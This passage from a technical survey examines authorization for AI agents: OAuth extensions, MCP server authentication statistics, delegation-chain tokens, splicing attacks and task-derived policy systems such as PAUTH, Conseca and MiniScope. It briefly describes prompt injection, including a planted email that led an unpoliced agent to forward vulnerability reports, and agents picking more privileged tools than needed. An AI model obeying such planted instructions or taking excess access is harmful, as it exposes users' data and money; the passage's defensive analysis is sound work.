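### Permissions with amounts and payees

OAuth has an extension for such details. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a field called `authorization_details`, which contains structured data instead of a short label. Adapted from their example of a bank payment, a request to pay for the Lisbon hotel could look like this:

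```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "payment_initiation",
      "actions": ["initiate"],
      "locations": ["https://pay.example/payments"],
      "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "240.00" },
      "creditorName": "Hotel Miradouro"
    }
  ]
}
```

The authorization server can now ask the traveller whether she wants to pay 240 euros to Hotel Miradouro. If she agrees, it makes the same details available to the payment service, either in the token or when the service looks the token up. The payment service can then refuse a charge of 300 euros or a payment to another hotel.

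The extension is also stricter than A2A about unrecognized fields. If assistant A adds `"refundable": true` and the payment type has no such field, the authorization server must reject the whole request. The rejection alerts assistant A that the payment service can't enforce the condition.

Developers still have to be careful when combining permissions in one entry. If an entry lists the actions `read` and `write` and the data types `contacts` and `photos`, it requests both actions on both types, so a client that only needs to read contacts and change photos has to send two entries. The details in a request can also reveal private information to the authorization server and the services that receive the token. For example, a request that mentioned wheelchair assistance would disclose the traveller's condition.

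### Why services need a shared vocabulary

The extension standardizes the structure that holds the permission details but leaves each service to define most of their meaning. As a result, software can't always tell from the values alone whether a new request asks for more or less than the user approved. Suppose she approved 240 euros and an agent now requests 200. If the approved amount was a maximum, the new request is narrower. If it was the exact price of an invoice, the new request is for a different payment, which she never saw.

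Lodderstedt and colleagues give a simpler example, in which one service may treat permission to write as including permission to read, while another may keep the two separate. They state that no standard method exists for comparing two arbitrary requests, so each type of request needs its own rules. They also warn authorization servers against simply comparing the data field by field.

*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft from June 2026, would help with part of this by letting clients look up information about a service's request types, which companies otherwise have to agree on privately. Assistant A could then find out how a payment service expects to receive an amount. The draft would also standardize the error for a request with too little detail. But even with published definitions, two companies could still understand "refundable" differently.

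Adoption is a further obstacle, since MCP's authorization rules don't list this extension among their standards either. The extension also doesn't by itself keep the traveller's total under 600 euros, because she sets that limit before anyone has chosen a flight or hotel. A payment company could define a "trip budget" type and count each charge against it, but would miss anything she paid for elsewhere. She could instead approve each payment separately, though Sharma and colleagues object that users who face many such requests start approving them automatically. That is a serious concern for a task with dozens of calls, but less so for a trip with two purchases.

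### How many services use OAuth

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They searched the public internet for MCP servers, contacted 28,715 candidates and confirmed that 7,973 were live.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
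| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

An API key is a password that a program uses. It typically stays valid until someone replaces it, and it has no standard consent screen.

The 40.55% figure probably overstates the risk, because most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One, however, gave anyone access to over 5,000 customer records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Among the servers that required credentials, 51% used OAuth and 49% used fixed keys.

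An older study, Astrix Security's *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, found a much smaller share for OAuth. It found that 88% of servers needed credentials. According to the NHI Mgmt Group's summary, 53% relied on fixed keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. The gap between the studies doesn't mean that OAuth use more than tripled in a year, because they may cover different kinds of server. Astrix analysed the code of 5,200 open-source servers, according to Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics*, and many of those may run only on their developers' own computers. Astrix also found that 79% passed API keys through environment variables, settings a program reads when it starts. MCP broadly recommends this for local servers.

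Fixed keys also persist because MCP can't make the services behind its servers support OAuth. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many of them don't, so users have to supply a key.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organizations ran their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% gave agents their own identities. When several agents share a key, the service can't use it to identify which agent deleted an event.

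### How well they use it

A server that uses OAuth may still omit important checks. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in each server. Flaws involving automatic registration appeared in 96.6% of the servers. For example, some authorization servers let an attacker register a program with any return address and then sent the victim's authorization code there. The researchers also found that 85.7% of the servers had problems such as accepting requests without PKCE or not showing the user where the code would go. They confirmed each flaw by hand without accessing real users' data.

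The 119 servers aren't typical, though. They make up about 5% of the OAuth servers in the study, and the researchers chose only servers that offered automatic registration. They couldn't test 316 others because of strict company controls, and those servers may well have been more secure. The study also predates the July 2026 rules, which deprecate automatic registration. The most common type of flaw should therefore become rarer as servers switch to web addresses.

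Over-broad scopes are harder to measure because researchers would have to compare each token with the task at hand. The study's nine types of flaw don't include them. Sharma and colleagues instead simulated calls that stayed within a permitted operation but changed the amount or the recipient. All of them passed an OAuth-style check, almost by definition, since an ordinary scope contains neither detail. The simulation doesn't show how often real agents make such calls.

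### Whether OAuth is enough for agents

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that companies need to apply OAuth consistently, not replace it. None of the main ideas in MCP's July revision are new. Businesses have checked issuers, bound credentials and added scopes for years, and they already run background programs that keep working after the user has left. Agents make these situations more common, but the existing methods still apply. The flaws that Zhou and colleagues found support this argument to some extent, because many of the servers they tested omitted checks that OAuth or MCP already describes. But if every tested server had a flaw, applying OAuth well is difficult.

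Sharma and colleagues consider OAuth the wrong tool for agents, even when a company sets it up carefully. A conventional app makes the calls its developers programmed, so a user who grants it a broad scope can roughly predict what it will do. An agent chooses its calls as it works, and an attacker may influence those choices. Sharma and colleagues would instead have services derive permission for each call from the user's task. Otsuka and colleagues add that OAuth handles a single delegation well but not a chain of agents, and that its scopes aren't tied to an agent's skills.

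The two sides largely address different questions. Tabata asks whether a token is genuine and reaches the right service, which any replacement for scopes would still need to establish. Sharma and colleagues ask what the agent does next. OAuth is enough for the calendar, since the traveller wants to allow only reading.

This criticism is strongest when the user has one exact action in mind. If she asks an agent to pay $100, a cap of $500 would still let it pay $499. But the Lisbon traveller doesn't know the prices yet and is content with any total up to 600 euros, so a spending cap would work well for her if one service tracks all the payments.

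## Passing authority from one agent to the next

With OAuth, the traveller can lend assistant A access to a service, but company B's travel agent and company C's hotel agent may need some of her authority too. She and the three agents then form a delegation chain, in which each agent should pass on no more authority than it received. This rule is called attenuation. Published OAuth standards provide a way to record who is in the chain, but the methods for proving that authority shrank along the way are still drafts.

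### Sharing the user's token

The simplest way to give company B access is for assistant A to forward its own access token. If this is a bearer token for a hotel booking service, the service will also accept it from company B's agent. But the token identifies only the traveller and assistant A, so the service can't block company B without blocking assistant A too.

Company B also receives all the access that assistant A has, even if it needs only a little of it. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) gives the example of a token for checking flight availability that also lets its holder buy the ticket and charge a corporate card.

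A better way is to get a new token for each agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program can trade one token for another, with two kinds of result. With impersonation, the new token looks like the traveller's own, and according to Token Protocol Explorer, a tutorial website, a service can't tell the two apart. The new token can have fewer permissions than the original, but it still hides company B from the hotel service. With delegation, the new token names both the traveller and the agent acting for her.

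### Token exchange and the record of actors

For now, suppose that all three agents can use the hotel service's authorization server. Company B's agent gets its token as follows:

1. It sends the server the token it received from assistant A, which establishes whose authority it wants to use.
2. It adds a second token that identifies itself, and states which scopes it needs.
3. The server checks both tokens against its own rules.
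4. The server returns a new token that names the traveller as the subject and company B's agent as the actor.

Company C's agent then does the same with company B's token. Each new token keeps the earlier actors in a nested field called `act`:

| Token held by | Actors, latest first | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | A | `hotel.search hotel.book hotel.cancel` |
| Travel agent B | B, A | `hotel.search hotel.book` |
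| Hotel agent C | C, B, A | `hotel.search` |

Without its time fields, the last token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.hotels.example",
  "sub": "user-123",
  "aud": "https://hotels.example",
  "scope": "hotel.search",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://company-c.example/hotel-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://company-b.example/travel-agent",
      "act": {
        "sub": "https://assistant-a.example/client.json"
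      }
    }
  }
}
```

The hotel service can now apply separate rules to company C's agent and log its calls under its own name.

However, only the scope limits what the listed actors may do, and the authorization server decides on the scope separately at each exchange. The `act` field would look the same even if the server had given company C's agent permission to cancel bookings, which company B's agent never had. A well-designed server would refuse to add that permission, but the hotel service has to rely on the server to do so.

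*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) points out that the standard's list of actors was never meant for enforcement. A service should base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat the earlier actors as audit history.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, note that the history omits the restrictions that applied at each step. The authorization server alone writes the history, so it also contains no evidence that assistant A agreed to involve company C. They propose a second field with one signed record per handoff. Each record can include the permissions passed on and a signature from the agent that passed them on, but both are optional.

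### Combining unrelated tokens

In February 2026, another weakness, called delegation chain splicing, was reported on the mailing list of the OAuth working group, part of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops OAuth. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) summarizes the problem. Token exchange uses one token for the user's authority and another for the acting agent, and the server can find both valid even though they come from unrelated delegations. If an attacker controls an agent in the middle of a chain, the server might sign a record of a delegation that never took place.

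This weakness poses less risk to a service that ignores the earlier actors, as the standard intends. It matters more to a company that relies on the record, for example to investigate a disputed booking or to limit how many agents may take part.

To prevent splicing, either the server has to check that the two tokens belong together, or each step has to leave evidence that nobody can attach to another chain. Sweeney's protocol does the latter with signed receipts that identify the old and new tokens, the two agents and the permissions passed on. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) also proposes signed receipts, so that a service doesn't have to rely only on whoever issued the latest token.

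### Crossing to another company's authorization server

In practice, the three companies are likely to have separate authorization servers, and company B's server has no reason to accept a token from company A's. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe how to cross that boundary. If assistant A needs access to company B's travel service, the procedure is:

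1. Assistant A finds company B's authorization server.
2. It sends its current token to company A's authorization server and names company B's server as the destination.
3. Company A's server returns an authorization grant, which is a signed document intended for company B's server.
4. Assistant A presents the grant to company B's server.
5. Company B's server checks the signature with company A's public key and issues an access token of its own.
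6. Assistant A uses that token at company B's travel service.

Company B's agent can repeat the procedure to reach company C. The grant in the draft's example lasts only 60 seconds. Each grant should name a single authorization server, so that company B's server can't pose as the client and present the grant to company C's server.

The two companies have to establish trust beforehand, usually by exchanging keys. Company B's server must also refuse the request if it can't identify the user. The Lisbon traveller has never dealt with company B and may have no account there, so the companies would first have to agree on how to refer to her.

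Her limits aren't guaranteed to carry over either. Company A's server may add, change or remove information when it writes the grant, and the draft doesn't define a format for the information the server passes on. Sweeney observes that identity chaining preserves the user's identity but doesn't restrict what each agent may do.

A related IETF draft, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, covers companies that already trust the same identity provider for single sign-on. The identity provider confirms the user's identity, so she doesn't have to sign in again. Kasselman and colleagues expect businesses to use it to connect their software services. This approach would suit an employee whose employer has approved all three agents, but a private traveller may have no identity provider that all three companies accept.

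Software companies have already built parts of this. The review record for identity chaining lists implementations from Keycloak, Okta, Auth0 and Ping Identity, although the Okta and Auth0 products are for the single sign-on version.

### Transaction tokens inside one company

A booking at company B may also pass through several internal services, such as one that checks prices and one that takes payment. If these services all pass along the same access token, an attacker who finds it in a log file could start a new booking with a higher price.

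*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a separate token for such internal calls. Company B exchanges the access token for one that contains the user's identity and the details of this transaction, such as a price of 240 euros. According to the paper, nobody can use the new token as an access token, reuse it for another transaction or change the amount. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds one field for the agent performing the action and another for the person or system that started it.

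Transaction tokens work only inside one trust domain, which here means company B's own systems. When company B's agent has to call company C, it can exchange the transaction token for a suitable access token, which again raises the question of what the new token permits.

### Restrictions that nobody can remove

Token exchange relies on a server to keep authority from growing as it passes between agents. The alternative is a token whose authority any holder can limit without contacting a server, and later holders cannot remove those limits.

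Macaroons, a type of token presented at a security conference in 2014, work this way. They use a function called HMAC, which calculates a short code from a secret key and a message. Without the key, nobody can produce the right code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. If the hotel service has a secret key k and issues a token with the identifier id, the codes are

s₀ = HMAC(k, id)

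s₁ = HMAC(s₀, r₁)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are restrictions. Suppose assistant A receives s₀ and adds r₁, "at most 260 euros". It sends company B the identifier, the restriction and s₁. Company B adds r₂, "search only", and sends company C the identifier, both restrictions and s₂.

To remove r₂, company C would need s₁, which it can't calculate from s₂. It can add a third restriction by using s₂ as the key. Adding "at most 300 euros" would change nothing, because all the restrictions apply at once. The hotel service recalculates the codes from k and then checks every restriction.

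But macaroons are awkward to use between companies. Asor notes that verifying one requires the secret key, which can also create new tokens. Niyikiza adds that a macaroon doesn't require its holder to prove possession of a key, so a thief can use a stolen macaroon. A later design, Biscuit, uses public-key signatures, which anyone can check without being able to create them. But Biscuit expresses its rules in a logic language, so every service needs software that can evaluate them.

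### Signed delegation chains

The 2026 drafts by Niyikiza and Asor apply the same idea to the signed JSON tokens that OAuth services already use. Niyikiza defines C(T) as the set of all tool calls that a token T permits, including their arguments. A token that one agent derives from another must satisfy

C(child) ⊆ C(parent).

In Asor's format, company B's token might contain the following, with the keys, hashes and several standard fields left out:

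```json
{
  "sub": "user-123",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "agent_delegation",
      "scopes": ["hotel.search", "hotel.book"],
      "constraints": [
        { "key": "price_eur", "max": 260 }
      ]
    }
  ],
  "del_depth": 1,
  "del_max_depth": 3
}
```

The last two fields give the token's position in the chain, counting from zero, and the maximum length of the chain.

Suppose company C's agent now asks for permission to search and cancel, at prices up to 300 euros. Its new token can contain only the overlap between this request and company B's token, which is searching at prices up to 260 euros. The whole chain would look like this:

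| | Assistant A | Travel agent B | Hotel agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | All hotel operations | Search, book | Search |
| Maximum price | 260 euros | 260 euros | 260 euros |
| Expires | 18:00 | 17:00 | 16:00 |

When company C's agent calls the hotel service, it sends all three tokens. Asor requires the service to check them in this order and refuse the call at the first failure:

1. Check the signature on every token, and check that the first comes from an issuer the service trusts.
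2. Calculate a hash of each parent token, a short code that changes if the token does, and compare it with the hash stored in the child.
3. Check that the positions are in sequence and the chain isn't too long.
4. Check that each token permits no more than its parent.
5. Check that no token has expired or outlives its parent.
6. Check that the sender has the private key that belongs to the last token.
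7. Check a saved list of withdrawn tokens.
8. Check that the requested operation is within the last token's permissions.

The fourth step stops an agent from expanding its own permissions, which the `act` field can't do. If company C's agent raised its own maximum to 300 euros, the signature could still be valid, but the service would reject the chain. The second step prevents splicing, in which a token from one customer's chain is attached to another's. Company B's agent may hold tokens for several customers with similar permissions, so the hash ties company C's token to the Lisbon traveller's.

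The two drafts differ in how later agents can add restrictions. In Asor's draft, each token must keep all of its parent's restrictions and can add others. In Niyikiza's, once a token restricts any of a tool's arguments, later tokens must list exactly the same arguments. Company B couldn't add "refundable only" unless assistant A had already listed the argument for refundability, perhaps with a wildcard that accepts any value. Assistant A therefore has to anticipate which details a later agent might want to restrict.

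Niyikiza ties permission more closely to a particular call. The agent signs the tool's name and exact arguments for each call, so nobody can change a price of 240 euros to 260 on the way to the service. The signature methods are well established, but Niyikiza describes the rules for comparing permissions as new and their formal verification as still in progress.

### Weak points of signed chains

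Creating a narrower token doesn't cancel the broader one. On the OAuth mailing list in June 2026, a reviewer named Neil asked what would stop the last agent from reusing an earlier token, since it receives the whole chain. A macaroon avoids this problem because the last agent never sees the earlier codes.

The main protection is assistant A's private key. Company C's agent has a copy of assistant A's token but not the key, so a service that carries out the sixth check will reject the token. Asor also recommends short lifetimes and a way to withdraw tokens early. None of this stops assistant A from using the broader token it legitimately holds.

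The whole chain can also reveal too much. The hotel service can read the 260-euro maximum in the tokens and could raise the price of a 240-euro room. A restriction to step-free rooms would hint at the traveller's mobility condition to every company that receives the chain. Kasselman and colleagues advise companies to keep personal information in tokens to a minimum, but a service can't check a restriction offline without seeing it.

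Company B's agent still needs a way to send the chain. Niyikiza leaves this to each deployment, so companies that use A2A would have to agree on where to put the tokens.

### Offline checks or a central server

Niyikiza and Asor designed their tokens so that agents can create them and services can check them without contacting an authorization server. Niyikiza argues that contacting the server at every handoff is impractical when agents make many calls in quick succession, cross company boundaries or have unreliable connections. If the server failed, all delegation would stop.

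Sweeney takes the opposite approach and involves a central delegation server at every step. To pass on authority, an agent must send a request to this server, which checks that the new permissions are narrower than the old ones. The server also keeps the user's credentials and makes the calls to other services, so the agents never hold the credentials. Its tokens last an hour at most, and Sweeney recommends 15 minutes.

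A central server receives every call, so unlike an offline check, it can enforce a limit such as ten calls per token. If the traveller cancels the trip, the server can also refuse the next request from any agent in the chain, whereas a service that checks tokens offline might accept a withdrawn one until it updates its list. Asor's token format also doesn't limit how many agents company B can delegate to, so company B could give five hotel agents a token for 260 euros each, and every one of them could book a room.

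Some offline checks also need shared records in practice. An attacker who intercepts a signed booking request might send it again within seconds, while the signature is still valid. Niyikiza therefore requires services to keep a record of the requests they receive whenever a repeat would do harm. A hotel service with several servers would have to share that record among them.

For the Lisbon trip, the central server seems the better choice, because it's important to count the purchases and a short delay hardly matters when there are only two. However, companies A, B and C would all have to trust the company that runs the server, which would see every booking. Offline chains suit tasks with hundreds of small, harmless calls. Asor regards the two approaches as complementary, and describes a setup in which a central server issues the tokens and services still check the chain.

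### The AIMS framework

Kasselman and colleagues combine many of the existing methods in a framework they call the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). It is a model of the functions that companies need, not a product, and several systems can share the work. Each layer depends on the ones below it:

- Every agent has exactly one identifier, such as `spiffe://company-b.example/travel-agent`.
- Short-lived credentials prove that the agent controls its identifier. A provisioning system issues and renews them after checking the agent's software and surroundings.
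- Authentication establishes which agent is calling, and authorization determines what it may do.
- Monitoring, policy and compliance checks cover what happens over time.

Kasselman and colleagues reject fixed API keys as proof of an agent's identity. They recommend identity chaining for access between companies and require audit logs that let investigators reconstruct what an agent did and with whose authority. In *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), Carleton, who works at Anthropic, adapts the framework to platforms that host many agents for each customer.

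Under AIMS, a service has to consider both the user's identity and the agent's. A relational model can make that decision explicit by treating delegation as a relationship between the user and an agent. The service then calculates permission as an intersection:

P = D ∩ K ∩ S

Here, D is the set of actions the user has delegated along the chain, K is the set the current context allows, and S is the set the token's scope covers. For example, the traveller may have delegated searching and booking, and the context may allow both until the conference begins. If company C's token covers only searching, P contains only searching until the conference begins. After that, P is empty even if the token is still valid.

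The calculation can give the wrong result if its inputs are incomplete or wrong. For example, the hotel service can check the date and read the scope, but it may have no way to find out that the traveller has cancelled her trip.

### Which proposals are standards

Token exchange is the only published standard among the main proposals. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless renewed. A working group that adopts a draft agrees to develop it but may still change it substantially.

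The framework by Kasselman and colleagues began as an individual draft. The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) group has since adopted it and replaced it with its own version. The group hasn't adopted *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), which also concerns agents' identities. According to Sweeney, the OAuth working group's charter has explicitly included agents acting for users since June 2026, and several dozen individual drafts now address some part of the problem.

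| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Token exchange, by Jones and colleagues | Published as a Proposed Standard |
| Identity chaining, by Schwenkschuster and colleagues | Adopted; awaiting final editing in August 2026 |
| Transaction tokens, by Tulshibagwale and colleagues | Adopted; due to go to the IETF's steering group in December 2026 |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Adopted by an IETF working group; fifth version dated May 2026 |
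| AIMS, by Kasselman and colleagues | Adopted by WIMSE |
| Signed delegation records, by Liu and colleagues | Individual; expires 8 December 2026 |
| Attenuating tokens, by Niyikiza | Individual; expires 17 December 2026 |
| Central delegation server, by Sweeney | Individual; expires 29 January 2027 |
| Platforms with many agents, by Carleton | Individual; expires 4 February 2027 |
| Signed delegation chains, by Asor | Individual; expires 7 March 2027 |
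| WIMSE for AI agents, by Ni and Liu | Individual; this version expired 1 September 2026 |
| Transaction tokens for agents, by Raut | Individual; this version expired 6 October 2026 |

The adopted drafts mostly cover how to identify the caller and carry that information between systems. Only individual drafts would let a hotel service check for itself that no agent passed on more authority than it had. Asor intends to converge with Niyikiza's draft, but for now a company that builds on either one can't expect other companies' agents to process its tokens.

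### What a valid chain can't prove

Even if the companies solve all of this, company B's agent could still book an unsuitable hotel. Suppose it books a room in Lisbon for 240 euros. Every signature is valid, the price is under the maximum, and each agent passed on less authority than it had, but the hotel is an hour from the conference centre, at the top of a long flight of stairs.

Niyikiza lists this among the problems that the tokens don't address. The tokens restrict which tools an agent may use and with which arguments, but not which of the permitted calls it makes, in what order or how often. An agent can follow an injected instruction to choose a particular hotel without exceeding its token's permissions. The signatures also can't show that the agent considered the traveller's preferences, since the token may never have contained them.

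An error in the first token is even harder to notice. If assistant A turns "600 euros for the whole trip" into a token that allows up to 600 euros for the hotel, each later agent can lower that figure but has no reason to question it. The hotel service can then check the entire chain correctly and still approve a 500-euro room.

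## Turning a user's words into limits that software can check

A delegation chain protects a wrong limit as securely as a right one, so a lot depends on who first turns the user's words into a rule. Suppose the traveller looks at an offer and writes "book it, under 600 euros, refundable". A person would understand her, but a payment service can only apply her limits if the rule states which payments count towards the 600 euros, whether fees count, and until when she must be able to cancel for a full refund.

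Kasselman and colleagues leave this step out of scope, and Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension for detailed permissions, provides fields without explaining how to fill them from a sentence. The authorization server can't catch a mistake either, because it receives only the agent's request for access and not the user's original request (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025, *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*).

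### When a translation is faithful

Zhou and Zhang state a condition that any implementation of a user's policy should meet:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the policy the user approved, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects it permits. M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement the policy, and E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls would allow. The function α translates each real effect into the policy's terms, for example by replacing an email address with the person it belongs to. In words, every effect the implementation allows must be one the approved policy permits.

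In their example of the summary S meant only for Alice, ⟦P⟧ contains a single effect:

⟦P⟧ = {send S to Alice}

A general credential for sending mail also allows "send S to Bob", which is not in ⟦P⟧, so the translation fails. It fails even if the agent never writes to Bob, because the condition applies to everything the controls allow. To fix this, either the mail service or a program that handles the request before it has to check the recipient and the content.

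This kind of gap seems common. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of several agent frameworks, found that the frameworks restrict which tools an agent can use but by default don't check whether each call is authorized given its actual arguments.

Software can test the condition automatically only if the policy is written in a simple enough formal language, α misses no effects, and the agent has no unmonitored route to the outside. Zhou and Zhang therefore propose effect contracts, which list the data a tool may access, who it may send data to, and what it may change. If a hotel tool starts forwarding guests' details to an advertising company, its contract has to change even if its name and inputs stay the same.

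A system that blocks everything satisfies the condition, so a test also has to count the permitted work that the system blocks. If P itself is wrong, a faithful implementation still enforces the wrong limit.

### Deriving exact operations from the task

Sharma and colleagues try to authorize only the operations that a task implies. Their system, Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization (PAUTH), works as follows:

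1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent's software sends it to every service involved.
2. Each service has its own language model translate the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
3. Ordinary code extracts the part of the program that determines calls to that service. The researchers call this part a natural-language slice.
4. When a service returns a value, it signs an "envelope" containing the value and a record of how it arose.
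5. When a call arrives, the service recalculates the expected arguments from the signed values. It accepts a match and asks the user about anything else.

In one example, the user wants to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Slightly simplified, Chase's slice is:

```text
let balance = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert balance > 1000
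Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", balance / 4)
```

If Citi provides a signed balance of $1,200, Chase accepts a transfer of $300 to the card account but questions a transfer of $301, or a transfer of $300 to anyone else.

In a shopping example closer to the Lisbon trip, the user wants the cheapest item under $80, and the bank pays only if envelopes from the shop show that the item was within budget and the payment equals the cart total. Similarly, a hotel's payment service could add the airline's signed price to the room price and compare the sum with 600 euros.

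The researchers tested PAUTH on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for instance by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. It stopped all 634 calls. With the original wording, 71 tasks ran without interrupting the user, and the other 29 led to a question because they left something open, such as the time of a restaurant reservation. After the researchers rewrote the tasks to be explicit, all 100 ran without a question, but removing the ambiguity is often the difficult part. "Find me a suitable hotel" would still lead to a question, because PAUTH treats anything a model must judge during the task as a value that no argument can match.

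The translation costs between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task, depending on the model, and every service pays for it separately. The Lisbon traveller's bigger problem is privacy. Each service has to read the full text of the task to work out what to expect, so if she mentions her mobility condition there, the hotel and the payment company also learn about it.

### Writing a policy from trusted information

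A policy can also permit a range of actions, so its writer doesn't have to predict each one. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system from Google in which a language model writes a new policy for every task. The model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and information that the developer considers trustworthy, such as the user's contacts. It doesn't receive the contents of emails or files, because an attacker could have planted instructions there. Ordinary code then checks each proposed action against the policy and gives the agent a reason for every refusal.

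For the request to answer urgent work emails, the model wrote a policy that bans deleting emails and allows sending them only if the sender is Alice, the address contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent". The policy also includes an explanation in plain language so that a person can review it.

However, the explanation in this example limits recipients to the user's list of work contacts, while the rule accepts anyone with a work address. As printed, the rule would even accept `eve@work.com.example.net`, because it doesn't require the address to end after "work.com". A user who read only the explanation would approve a narrower policy than the one the code enforces. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest a simpler rule language to avoid such complexity.

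They tested Conseca on 20 computer tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the model:

| Policy | Tasks completed, average of five trials | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column is based on a single planted email that asked the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to do the tasks in urgent emails. Without a policy, it forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. The agent completed two fewer tasks on average with Conseca than with no policy, partly because Conseca refused steps that a task didn't strictly need and the simple agent couldn't find another way. Tsai and Bagdasarian call these results preliminary, and both the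 model and the agent are now old.

Keeping untrusted text away from the policy writer can also deprive it of information it needs. If the traveller asks assistant A to follow the booking instructions in the conference organizer's email, the policy writer can't read the email, so it can't determine in advance which bookings to allow.

### Finding the smallest set of scopes

Many services offer only ordinary OAuth scopes, and for them the practical problem is to choose as few as possible. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, solve it without asking a language model. The agent submits a plan, which lists the calls it intends to make. MiniScope takes the operations that each scope permits from the service's documentation and then solves

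minimize Σ cost(v) · x_v

where x_v is 1 if it selects scope v and 0 if not, and every call in the plan must have at least one selected scope that permits it. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits.

Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can give an agent more access than it needs. Suppose a plan needs two calls. One scope covers the first call and permits four operations, another covers the second and permits four different ones, and a third covers both calls and permits five operations. Choosing call by call would give the agent eight operations, whereas MiniScope chooses the third scope. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorized through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

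MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have, and it blocks calls outside the approved scopes. In simulated use of Gmail over three months, users had to confirm something in 18% to 60% of cases, depending on how cautious they were.

Zhu and colleagues also gave the same plans to language models and asked them for the smallest sufficient set of scopes. Commercial models, including GPT-5, matched MiniScope's answer in 70% to 83% of cases, and open models in 20% to 34%. The commercial models typically erred by choosing too much access rather than too little, especially for plans that involved several services.

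Companies make the same mistake. The researchers found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, only let users read emails, but it requested permission to change and delete them too.

The smallest set of permissions isn't always unique, though. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. It found more than one minimal set for 3.2% of the Google tasks and for about 30% to 33% of those on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's online services. These alternative sets always permitted different operations. MiniScope would pick the one with the fewest operations, but permitting two operations that delete files may be worse than permitting ten that read them.

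Neither MiniScope nor the scopes it selects restrict the text or recipient of an email. Zhu and colleagues chose this coarse level of control because they expect users to stop reading the requests if they have to approve every recipient.

### How the choice of plan fixes the authority needed

MiniScope minimizes the access for whatever plan the agent submits, but that plan may require more access than the task does. Suppose company B needs to know when the traveller can fly. It could read her calendar, or assistant A could work out the free dates and send only those. The first plan requires at least read-only access to the calendar, while the second gives company B no access to it.

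Zhou and Zhang conclude that least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access it needs, has to start when the agent chooses its plan. In their notation, the agent should look for a plan

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

where Π_q(g) contains the plans that achieve goal g well enough, A(π) is the authority that plan π needs, and G is what the user has already granted. Only if the agent finds no such plan should it ask for more access, propose a more modest result or ask what she meant. Some plans are hard to rank, for example when one reads sensitive files on the user's computer and the other sends less sensitive data to an outside company.

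Agents don't reliably choose the plan that needs the fewest permissions on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more privileged tool than necessary in more than 30% of cases. The paper proposes showing the agent a penalty for each permission while it plans. That could improve its choices, but the agent can ignore the penalty, so the limits still need a check outside the model.

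### Matching by meaning and predicting choices

El Helou and colleagues, from Cisco's Outshift, let the authorization server judge whether a requested tool fits the task. A trusted program passes the user's original words to the server, so the agent can't reword them. The researchers tested two methods. In the first, a model describes the ideal tool for the task, and the server looks for the tool with the most similar description. This method refused 45% of the tools that a task needed. In the second, the server simply asks a model whether the requested tool suits the task, which worked much better for simple tasks:

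| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Needed tools refused | Approvals for tools the task didn't need |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 1% | 7% |
| Two | 86% | 18% | 11% |
| Three | 72% | 43% | 19% |

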